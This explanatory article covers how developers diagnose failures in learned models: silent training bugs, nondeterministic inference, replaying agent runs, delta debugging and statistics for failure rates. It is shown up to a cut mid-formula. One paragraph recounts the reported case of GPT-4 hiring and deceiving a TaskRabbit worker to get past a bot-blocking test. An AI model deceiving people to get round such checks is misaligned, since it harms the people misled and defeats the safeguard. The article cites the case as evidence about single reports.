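# Diagnosing failures in learned models without stack traces

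## What a stack trace tells a developer, and what a learned model leaves out

Debugging means tracing a program's failure to its cause and removing that cause. A *failure* is an output that is wrong or unwanted by the developer's standard. A *fault* is what causes failures, such as a defect in the code, configuration or data. In ordinary software, developers often start from a *stack trace*, which lists the function calls active when the program failed and the line reached in each.

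A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. Learned models include image classifiers, chatbots and the systems at the core of AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. When a learned model gives a wrong answer, it usually runs to the end, just as it does when the answer is right, so it produces no stack trace. Its developers have to work out from other evidence what a crash would have shown them.

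### A program that crashes

An example in the documentation for *pdb*, Python's built-in debugger, shows what a trace provides. A function f takes a number x and prints 1 divided by x. The call f(0) stops with a ZeroDivisionError, and Python prints a trace with two entries: the line that called f, and the line inside f where the division failed. The developer can then run pdb.pm() to reopen the program at the point where it stopped and see that x is 0.

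The developer now has four things: the place of the failure, the path that led to it, the state of the program when it failed and, since typing f(0) again produces the same error, a way to repeat it. Traces from real programs are often less complete. According to the Python documentation's *traceback* page, each entry records a file name, a line number, a function name and the text of the line, but includes the values of local variables only if the developer turns on an option. If a user pastes a trace into a bug report, the developer may therefore have the place and the path but still need to work out the state and the input.

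Soltani, Hermans and Bäck (2020) interviewed 35 developers and surveyed 305 about bug reports. The respondents rated stack traces highly important, along with a description of the crash and the steps to reproduce it, and rated the software version and suggested fixes lower. In *Do Stack Traces Help Developers Fix Bugs?* (2010), Schröter, Bettenburg and Premraj examined 3,940 bug reports from the Eclipse programming environment that contained a trace and that they could match to a fix. The fix changed a function listed in the trace in 2,321 of them, or 59%, and changed only code outside the trace in the other 41%. Close to 90% of the fixes that changed a listed function touched one of the first ten entries.

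Zeller explains this gap in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) as a chain of events. Some input makes the program execute a defect in its code, which corrupts part of the program's state. Zeller calls this corruption an infection, and it spreads until something visibly goes wrong. The trace captures the last of these stages. In the example, the division inside f may be sound, and the fault may lie in the code that passed it a zero. The developer can work backwards from the crash by inspecting the program's state and judging at each step whether a value is sane.

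### Two wrong answers without a crash

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a moth "butterfly", and a language model answers a question about a drug by citing a nonexistent article attributed to plausible authors and a real journal.

The classifier turns the photograph into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds these numbers using the model's *weights*, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. The intermediate results are called *activations*. The last layer produces a score for every label, and the program returns the label with the highest score. The program runs the same code on the moth photograph as on an image it labels correctly, and only the numbers differ.

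The language model starts from a *prompt*, which is all the text it is given and may include the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and documents from a search. It computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Developers call the random draw *sampling* and control it with a setting called the *temperature*. The probability of drawing a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the top-scoring token every time. At ordinary temperatures, the same prompt can produce a real reference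 in one run and an invented one in the next, because the model draws each token of the citation based on its probability given the preceding text, without checking whether the article exists.

According to the Python documentation, the print_stack function can print the active function calls at any moment, even if the program hasn't crashed. A developer who used it while the model was producing the invented citation would see the same functions and line numbers as for a genuine one.

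Training sets a language model's weights, usually in several stages. *Pretraining* adjusts them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training on a smaller set of example prompts and the answers they want. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a *reward* (a score from human raters, another model or an automatic test), and an algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that score well. When the finished model goes into a product, software called a *harness* builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls and keeps the history.

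The invented citation could have any of several causes. The pretraining text may contain little about the drug. The example answers may all have ended with a reference, whether or not a good one existed. The reward may have favoured answers that looked well sourced. The harness may have dropped the search results from the prompt.

### Why no line is at fault

When a model labels a moth as a butterfly, the code that multiplies and adds is usually correct, so the developer has no line to repair. The error comes from the weights, and no single weight holds the rule for moths as a line of code might. Because the model uses the same weights for every input, changing them to correct the answer on one photograph can alter the answers on many others.

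The specification is also partly implicit. Python enforces the rule against dividing by zero, but nobody has written down the rule that separates moths from butterflies in photographs. If somebody could, the developer might not have needed a learned model. The developer uses a set of labelled examples instead, and some of the labels may be wrong. Zeller remarks that without a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises", and that programmers must decide whether they want the surprise. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) makes a similar point about the code libraries on which models run. A crash is an obvious failure in any program, but the correct result of a computation depends on the function, the input and the surrounding calls, so nobody can write one general test that catches every wrong result.

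A wrong answer also doesn't raise an exception, the signal that stops a program and produces a trace. Exceptions occur when an operation cannot go ahead or a programmer's check fails. "Butterfly" is a valid label and the invented citation is valid text, so neither raises one. Developers can add checks, such as looking up every reference in a library catalogue, and the program will then stop on an invented article with a stack trace. Because that trace will point to the lookup, the developer can use it to catch the wrong answer but not to find out why the model produced it.

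### When a line of code is at fault after all

Some wrong answers come from ordinary bugs. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, ran automatic checks on published models and found that GCViT, an image classifier in the timm library, had a bug that made its prediction for one picture depend on the other pictures in the same batch. A developer who saw only a wrong label could hardly have told that bug from poor training. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines a silent bug as one that makes a model compute or behave wrongly without a crash, a hang or an error message. It adds that users who notice the problem may blame their own code before they suspect the library.

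Training code can contain many such bugs. Developers follow a training run mainly through its *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the training examples, and the loss can fall even when something is broken. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training runs. Across five models and three training frameworks (shared code that teams use to build training jobs), it found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. In one, the loading code for the language model gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in each of its 32 expert sub-networks. The matrices were square, so no check on their shape failed. The loss started at 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the weights were loaded correctly, and then fell during training.

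In another case, the code that selects which tokens GLM-5.3-Flash should learn from left out the token that ends a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop. A user might see the chatbot run on past the end of its answer, long after the training job had finished without an error. Of the 32 silent problems, 29 were first found by comparing each part of training with a trusted reference, and one by watching whole runs for instability.

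*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors that developers had already diagnosed. User code caused 32% of them and frameworks another 32%, and most of the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. The paper's main example is BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 graphics processors. A bug in the optimizer, the code that updates the weights, limited the size of certain updates on the first processor only, so copies of the same weights on different processors drifted apart. No exception occurred and the loss looked normal. The developers noticed after 10 days, while investigating a different error. The percentages may not hold for undiagnosed errors, which the collection excludes.

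A bug in training code thus has its effect in a different program from the one that contains it. By the time anyone uses the model, the faulty code has stopped running and correct code is working with damaged weights. (The software that serves a finished model to its users can have silent faults of its own.)

### Systematic and random errors

A wrong answer may also have no underlying fault worth searching for. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026), a guide to extracting information from medical records, separates systematic errors from random ones. Systematic errors share a cause, such as a term missing from the system's dictionary, so one repair removes them all. Random errors come from new misspellings, highly ambiguous phrases or very rare contexts, and have no common cause. Adding special cases to catch random errors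 tends to make the system worse elsewhere, so the guide advises developers to document these errors and decide whether the remaining error rate is acceptable.

The guide puts hallucinations, meaning plausible content without support in the source, in a third category because, it says, the model generates them independently of what the text contains. This category is doubtful for diagnosis. A *systematic fault* makes failures more frequent on a describable kind of input or under a describable condition, and Patterson and colleagues advise testing whether error patterns correlate with prompt wording, input length or type of concept. If a model invents citations mostly for recently approved drugs, or mostly when the search returns nothing, there is a systematic fault to look for.

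### How practitioners debug neural networks

There is little interview evidence on how people diagnose failures in learned models. For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers, one of whom also has industry experience, and they present their findings as preliminary. The participants used experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases and Comet ML, which log and plot measurements from training, but much of the work was manual. They inspected outputs, added print statements, ran small tests and checked by hand the dimensions of arrays passed between stages. One had written scripts that add the details of every failure to a table, to look for patterns. The same participant found that a model was especially poor at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, so they gathered more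 data with such names and retrained it.

Participants wanted tools that suggest fixes as well as raise alarms, but they doubted that one automatic tool could handle the deeper problems. Four interviews are too few to show what is typical, especially in companies. Manual work is also common in companies, at least when training jobs fail. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 428 training failures on one production platform, where engineers had to analyse logs by hand in 89.9% of cases.

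*A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) divides debugging into four phases: detecting the issue, gathering evidence, analysing the model's behaviour, and refining the prompt, settings or training data. The developer then tests again. In one case, a model that had to fill gaps in computer code produced mostly correct code with the wrong indentation. The gaps in its training examples fell at logical boundaries, so the missing pieces rarely contained indentation for the model to learn from. After the model was trained on examples with gaps at random points, its first-attempt success on single-line gaps rose from 15% to 72%.

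That comparison does not cleanly test the diagnosis, because the first figure comes from the instruction-following version of the model and the second from its base version after the new training. The framework also relies on observing models from outside, and Shbita and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fully separate faults of design, training data and deployment without the history of the training data or access to the model's internals.

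Developers of learned models have no single record equivalent to the stack trace for f(0), but they have a partial replacement for each of the four things it contains.

| What the crash gave | What partly replaces it for a learned model |
|---|---|
| Place: the line that failed | For an agent, the step in its log whose error made the task fail; for a single answer, a component inside the model whose removal changes the answer |
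| Path: the calls that led there | The agent's ordered log of messages, tool calls and results; further back, the training examples or rewards that made the behaviour more likely |
| State: the value of x | The complete prompt and settings, and the activations for that input |
| Repetition: typing f(0) again | The saved input with its full context, run many times to measure how often it fails |

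## Recording a failure and making it happen again

In the Python example, the developer can repeat the crash by typing f(0) again. To repeat a learned model's failure, the developer needs a *failing case*, which is a record of the input on which the model failed and all the settings and context that could have affected its answer. Even with a complete record, the model may answer correctly on the next run. The developer then has to reproduce a *failure rate*, the share of repeated runs that fail.

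### What a failing case contains

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot invented a citation when answering a question about a drug. To reproduce the failure, the developer needs the whole prompt that was sent to the model, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the conversation history. If they rerun only the question, the model may answer correctly because they left out what caused the failure, such as an instruction to end every answer with a reference.

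The record should also include the exact model version. OpenAI's model name chat-latest points to the latest model available in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to it on 24 November 2026. A developer who saved only that name on 20 November and reran the prompt a week later would be testing a different model, so a correct answer would be little evidence about the original failure. Dated versions, which OpenAI calls snapshots, avoid this problem as long as they remain available.

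The developer also records the sampling settings, which include the temperature and, where the provider accepts one, the *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Without a record of the temperature, the developer may rerun the case at a setting where the failure is much rarer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a protocol for repeating agents' runs, recommends recording both the settings the developer requested and those the software actually sent. The model may not use either. According to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports a temperature, and OpenRouter ignores any value developers set. A developer who set it to zero could wrongly believe that they had turned off random sampling.

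For an agent, the developer also needs the result of every tool call, because the tools may return different results later. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Wikipedia's servers responded normally to an agent's request. When the researchers repeated the run, the servers rejected the same request with an error code that means "too many requests", so the agent faced a different problem.

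The harness version also matters. If a developer has since changed how the harness trims old messages, how it defines its tools or when it stops, the same user input leads to a different prompt or a different sequence of steps.

The last item is the hardware, which users of a hosted model usually can't see. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on two types of graphics processor, with two or four processors and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Across these 12 set-ups, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

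### Why the same prompt gives different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the top-scoring token. This is partly due to rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different results for 1230 + 4 + 4 depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about the same precision.

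Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order varies. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor, called *kernels*, divide long sums differently depending on the batch size. Each processor core can handle a whole sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so their traffic changes the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the token scores.

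Usually this makes no difference to the answer. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can swap their order, and the model then continues from different text. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have". Long chains of reasoning contain many near-ties, which helps explain why reasoning models varied most.

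A more common explanation is that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, and Yuan and colleagues also attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results. It also says that computing a language model's answer normally involves no step whose order depends on which core finishes first. If that is right, developers can remove the variation by writing *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

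The lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. At temperature zero, it sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, and 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same.

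The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the kernels. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the standard software, which may be acceptable for debugging but perhaps not for all of a company's traffic.

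SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running open-weight models, have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version, which builds on the lab's kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a similar mode, still in beta, for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and lists debugging as a use. Developers have also applied batch invariance to reinforcement learning, where the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights can otherwise compute slightly different probabilities. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a training run in which these probabilities matched exactly.

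*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an approach with less overhead, LLM-42, which generates text at normal speed, checks it and goes back where the check fails. It runs the check only for requests that need a repeatable answer, so the overhead depends on how many there are. Higher precision is another option. When Yuan and colleagues did all the arithmetic in 32 bits, their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics test no longer varied.

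At higher temperatures, the developer needs both a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic. The seed fixes the random draws, but rounding can still shift the probabilities the model draws from (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). Hosted services don't guarantee both. OpenAI described its seed setting as a best effort and supplied a code, the system_fingerprint, that changes when the company alters its servers' configuration. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the code both match. A post in OpenAI's user forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company has marked the setting as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

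### Reproducing a rate

If the eight completions with "New York City" had been the failure, a developer who reran the prompt 100 times would have had a 45% chance of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would have required about 370 independent runs. One clean rerun is therefore weak evidence against a reported failure, and a user's report can be accurate even if nobody in the company can repeat it.

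Agents commonly succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports this for 22.5% of model-task pairs in Toolathlon, a test of agents' tool use. Developers who find such a case can run it repeatedly and record the failure rate, such as 12 failures in 20 runs. A rate from 20 runs has a wide confidence interval, but it gives them a baseline for judging changes to the prompt or code.

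To measure how often failures recur, Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems and ran each task three more times from the start at temperature zero. The same failure recurred in 68% of the reruns, and in all three reruns for 41% of the cases. If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring, only about 31% would have recurred in all three reruns, so some failures must be much more repeatable than others. A language model judged whether each failure matched the original. The researchers checked 72 of its judgments, and the errors they confirmed were all missed recurrences, so the true rates are probably a little higher.

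Successful runs were unstable too. When the researchers repeated 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A developer who sees one good run after changing a prompt therefore can't conclude much from it.

### Replaying an agent's run

An agent's *trajectory* is the ordered log of its messages, tool calls and results during one task. If an agent fails at step 30, rerunning the task from the start may never reach the same situation. Luan and colleagues built a system that restarts the agents and intercepts each call to a model or tool. If the call matches the record, the system returns the recorded result; otherwise it stops. When it reaches the step where the failure arose, it lets the agents continue live.

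This raised the share of runs that reproduced the failure from 68% to 81%, and the share of cases that failed all three times from 41% to 52%. The gain per run was larger when there was more history to hold fixed, rising from about 10 percentage points when the system could reuse only two or three steps to about 26 points when it could reuse nine or more.

A developer can also replay the whole run from the record without calling the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that does this and can also run chosen steps live with new code. In one incident from the paper, an agent that should have traded about $1,000 of stock read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer can send the recorded order to a corrected trading tool and check that the tool refuses it. For all six recorded incidents, tests like this failed on the faulty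 code and passed on the corrected code.

Chawla and Koul used simulated models and wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together, so they showed that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would catch in practice. Replaying a model's recorded answers also can't measure how often the model makes the mistake. The developer has to run the model again to measure that, and the new run may include a tool call that isn't in the record. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore advises developers to decide in advance how to handle such calls.

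### Cutting the input down

A failing prompt may run to thousands of words, most of them irrelevant to the failure. *Delta debugging* is an automatic method for removing the parts that aren't needed to cause it. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) traces the method to the Mozilla browser, whose developers received bug reports with long web pages attached and wanted the shortest page that still caused the crash.

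The method, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced, starts by splitting the input in two and testing each half. If neither half fails, it splits the input into smaller parts, tests each part alone and then tests the whole input with one part removed at a time. Whenever a smaller version still fails, that version becomes the new starting point. The method stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear. Such a result is *1-minimal*, though a shorter failing input may exist.

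Suppose the chatbot's prompt has eight pieces: (1) a description of its role, (2) a note on tone, (3) an instruction to end every answer with a reference, (4) a disclaimer, (5) an earlier question, (6) its answer, (7) a message that the search found no articles and (8) the question about the drug. Suppose also that the model invents a citation if and only if the prompt contains pieces 3, 7 and 8.

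| Pieces in the test prompt | Invented citation? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4; 5–8 | No | Split into quarters |
| 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | No | Remove one quarter at a time |
| 3–8 | Yes | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | Yes | Drop 5 and 6 |
| 3; 4; 7; 8 (each alone) | No | Remove one piece at a time |
| 4, 7, 8 | No | Keep 3 |
| 3, 7, 8 | Yes | Drop 4 |
| 3, 8; 3, 7 | No | Stop, since 7 and 8 without 3 has already passed |

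After 16 tests, the developer has a prompt of three pieces. A plausible explanation for the failure is that the instructions require a reference but the search returned none. The developer doesn't yet know why the model outputs a made-up reference instead of a statement that it has nothing to cite.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied delta debugging to the worked examples in a prompt. They wanted to preserve a correct output, but the procedure is the same for preserving a failure. Across six models and two temperatures, they removed an average of 65% of the characters (range 38% to 87%). They ran each promising version a second time, and if the output changed, they classed the version as "unresolved" and did not accept it.

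When a failure is random, two runs may be too few. Suppose that the full prompt and the three correct reductions in the table each produce an invented citation 60% of the time. A developer who ran each version once would accept all three reductions only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Otherwise, they would keep at least one piece that has nothing to do with the failure. They could also remove a piece that matters. If the prompt without the search message still failed in 20% of runs, a single run that happened to fail would make the message look irrelevant.

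The developer therefore has to check whether a shorter version fails about as often as the original. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, ran each shorter version 30 times. They first grouped the original failures by kind, so that the method wouldn't switch from one failure to another, and then compared odds (the number of runs with the chosen failure divided by the number without it). They accepted a shorter version if the original's odds were at most 1.68 times the shorter version's and their tests detected no difference in the measured details of the failures. In the chatbot example, the original's odds are 1.5. A version that fails 50% of the time has odds of 1 and would meet the first condition, but one that fails 20% of the time has odds of 0.25 and would not.

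Running each of the 16 versions in the table 30 times would take 480 runs. To save time, Valle and colleagues also tried accepting a version provisionally after one run, checking it 30 times later, and going back if the check didn't confirm it. This was clearly faster in some of their tests, mostly those with long runs, and made little difference in others. Neither procedure guarantees a 1-minimal result.

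The researchers tested lift software, a wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by a learned model, all in simulation. In the lift tests, the shortened inputs always caused the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they had removed events that sometimes led the system elsewhere. The study didn't include chatbots, but if the same holds for prompts, shortening a failing prompt may also make the failure easier to repeat.

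Other reducers use knowledge of the input's structure. *AutoDiDact* (2026) surveys methods that use a language's grammar to avoid creating invalid text. It also covers methods that ask a language model to propose simplifications, which requires extra model calls for every reduction.

### When the original conditions are gone

A company that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights, but customers of a closed model depend on the provider to keep it available. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but the notice for a preview model can be as short as two weeks. OpenAI plans to withdraw gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16 on 11 December 2026. After that, developers who recorded failing cases on those versions can rerun those cases only on another model, unless they arrange dedicated capacity.

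Providers also restrict what developers can change in a recorded conversation. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the service may reject a request if anything before a block of the model's reasoning has changed since the model wrote it. A developer who deletes an early message to shorten a failing case may therefore need the model to write the later turns again, which can remove the failure. Anthropic's *Release notes* explain that if a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to an older model, the service drops the reasoning that Fable 5.2 wrote and processes the request without an error, so the older model works from less context.

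Privacy can keep the developer from seeing the failing input. Companies often limit which employees may read users' conversations, and a user's description of a bad answer rarely includes the full prompt. Even with full control of its models, Anthropic had difficulty reproducing bugs in 2025 and 2026. Chawla and Koul remove secrets and personal data before saving a recording, which makes it safer to keep but may delete the cause of the failure. One model in Zohra and Johnson's interviews missed names from one ethnic group, and replacing each name with "PERSON_1" would probably have made the failure disappear. The developer could instead substitute an invented name from the same group and check that the model still misses it.

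An agent may also have changed its environment during the failed run, by sending an email or deleting a file, or relied on a database that has since changed. Developers can reset a simulated environment before each attempt, and Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools only in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy where they can do no damage. If nobody saved the original state, developers can replay the recorded tool results only until the agent makes a request that isn't in the recording.

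## What one reported failure proves, and when it points to a systematic fault

In February 2026, a user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The exchange spread on social media and prompted several studies, including *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

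Each of the four answers proved that the model could fail in this way under the conditions of that conversation, but could not show how often the model fails or whether a systematic fault caused the failure.

Even a modest conclusion from one reported failure depends on a full record. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a well-known story that GPT-4 tried to get past a test that blocks bots by hiring and deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the deception came from the model.

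### Chance, selective reporting and competing causes

Models occasionally make mistakes on inputs they usually handle well. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of the same agent on the same 100 tasks at temperature zero. The agent failed 12 tasks in the first run. In the second run, it completed nine of those 12 and failed six that it had completed before. A developer looking for a common cause in the first 12 failures would mostly have been studying tasks the agent could do.

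The failures that reach a developer are also unrepresentative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that an incident is recorded only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that an AI system caused it and reports it, and a database picks up the report. Dramatic failures of consumer chatbots are more likely than most to be recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on English-language news, reflects what people report more than what happens.

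Drug regulators have the same problem. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* describes "notoriety bias", in which publicity about a side effect raises the number of reports without necessarily raising the number of cases. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a week about each of two drugs, one old and one new, and invents a citation in 1% of its answers about each. Users report 2% of the invented citations about the old drug but, after a newspaper article about the new drug, 20% of those about the new one. The developer receives two reports about the old drug and 20 about the new one, although the failure rates are equal. Unlike most regulators, the developer can often check whether the rates differ by randomly sampling answers about each drug from the logs.

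Test sets can have a similar bias. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests with a hidden impossibility. The researchers kept the requests that a strong model failed and rewrote those it solved too easily. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues designed the set to expose weaknesses, so its percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

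Finally, a single failure usually has several possible causes, as the invented citation did. A model that recommends walking to the car wash may lack the relevant fact, have the fact but not use it, or give too much weight to the short distance. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected conversations and ratings from users and found failures in 45 of 194 conversations. For some of the 45, the transcript and the user's notes didn't contain enough evidence to assign any cause.

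To find out whether a single reported failure points to a systematic fault, the developer can ask whether the exact input fails again, whether close variants fail, and whether other inputs of the same kind fail more often than inputs of different kinds. Each question needs a different test, and a yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the next.

### Does the same input fail again?

The developer reruns the saved case and counts the failures. Wunderlich did this for Opper, a company that sells access to many models, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. When each model was run once, 42 of the 53 gave the wrong answer. In ten more runs each, 33 models were always wrong, 15 were sometimes wrong and five were always right. Sonar was right on the single run but wrong on all ten reruns, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right on six of the ten.

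A *confidence interval* shows how precisely such a count estimates the true failure rate. The lower limit of an exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, is the failure rate at which the developer would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing this many failures or more. The upper limit is the rate at which they would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing this many or fewer. For one failure in one run, the lower limit is 2.5%, because a model with that failure rate fails a single run 2.5% of the time.

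| Result | Exact 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 failures in 10 runs | 69% to 100% |
| 3 failures in 50 runs | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| 0 failures in 50 runs | 0% to 7.1% |

A model with no observed failures can therefore still have a substantial failure rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the *rule of three* as a quick estimate for samples of more than 30. After no failures in n runs, the rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 6% for 50 runs. At that rate, the developer would still see 50 clean runs in a row about 5% of the time. (The limit in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.) The five models that Wunderlich calls reliable were right ten times out of ten, but a model with that record could still fail on as many as 31% of runs.

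Many textbooks give a simpler interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this interval is usually too narrow for small samples. After 0 failures in 50 runs, it contains only 0%, which would mean that the model never fails. The exact interval is often wider than necessary. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for 3 failures in 50 runs goes from 2.1% to 16.2%.

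These formulas all assume that the developer chose the runs before seeing the results. A user reports a run because it failed, so the lower limit of 2.5% doesn't apply to it. Even a model that fails once in 10,000 runs will lead to such a report if enough people use it. The developer should estimate the failure rate from the reruns alone.

### Do close variants fail?

A model may fail on an input every time because of the way it is worded. A developer can check this by changing details that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the failure persists. Li and colleagues wrote the car-wash question in six ways and compared the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to "walk" and "drive". Six of the seven preferred walking in all six versions. When the researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, the same six models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres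 and 3 kilometres, so their mistake depends on a short distance and not on one particular sentence.

The text around the question also affects the answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six system prompt conditions. With no system prompt, the model was wrong all 20 times. When the prompt included facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home, the model was right six times. When the prompt instead told it to write out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 17 times. With both of these and some retrieved background, it was right all 20 times.

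The gap between six and 17 has a *p-value* of 0.001, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both prompts had the same success rate. Missing information is unlikely to be the whole cause, since the model usually failed even when the prompt included the facts. Jo credits the step of stating the task, but the experiment had no prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the benefit may come from writing more before answering.

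Developers should test variants inside the full prompt their product uses. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that the instruction that gave 100% correct answers in a 10-line prompt gave between 0% and 30% in a 60-line prompt from a working product.

### Do other inputs of the same kind fail more than the rest?

A systematic fault makes failures more frequent on some describable kind of input, so the developer needs a comparison group to detect one. Summerfield and colleagues point out that perfect behaviour is the wrong comparison, because random variation produces some errors even where nothing in particular is wrong.

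Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 142 everyday questions, each with an unstated requirement, and ran each question ten times. Some questions, like the one about the car wash, required an object to be at the destination. In others, the obvious method couldn't do the job or the shop didn't offer the service. The models averaged 61.5% correct when an object had to be present and between 82% and 93% on the four other kinds of question. This gap is much better evidence of a systematic fault than wrong answers about car washes alone, however many there are.

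A model that always recommends driving would answer the car-wash type of question correctly without accounting for the requirement, so the researchers built 100 matched pairs in which a small edit removes the requirement, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. Ten models chose the more cautious option in 12% to 39% of cases where nothing required it, compared with 10% for human raters. When the requirement did apply, the models still did worst where an object had to be present, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for the other kinds of requirement.

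Repeated runs can make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer asks a chatbot ten questions about recently approved drugs, 20 times each. The chatbot invents a citation every time for two of the questions and never for the other eight, so 40 of the 200 runs fail, or 20%. If all 200 runs were independent, the *standard error* (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) would be √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 percentage points. But the developer has sampled only ten questions, and running one of them 20 times gives almost no evidence about the next new drug, though it gives good evidence about that question.

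*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s − m)(s′ − m) )

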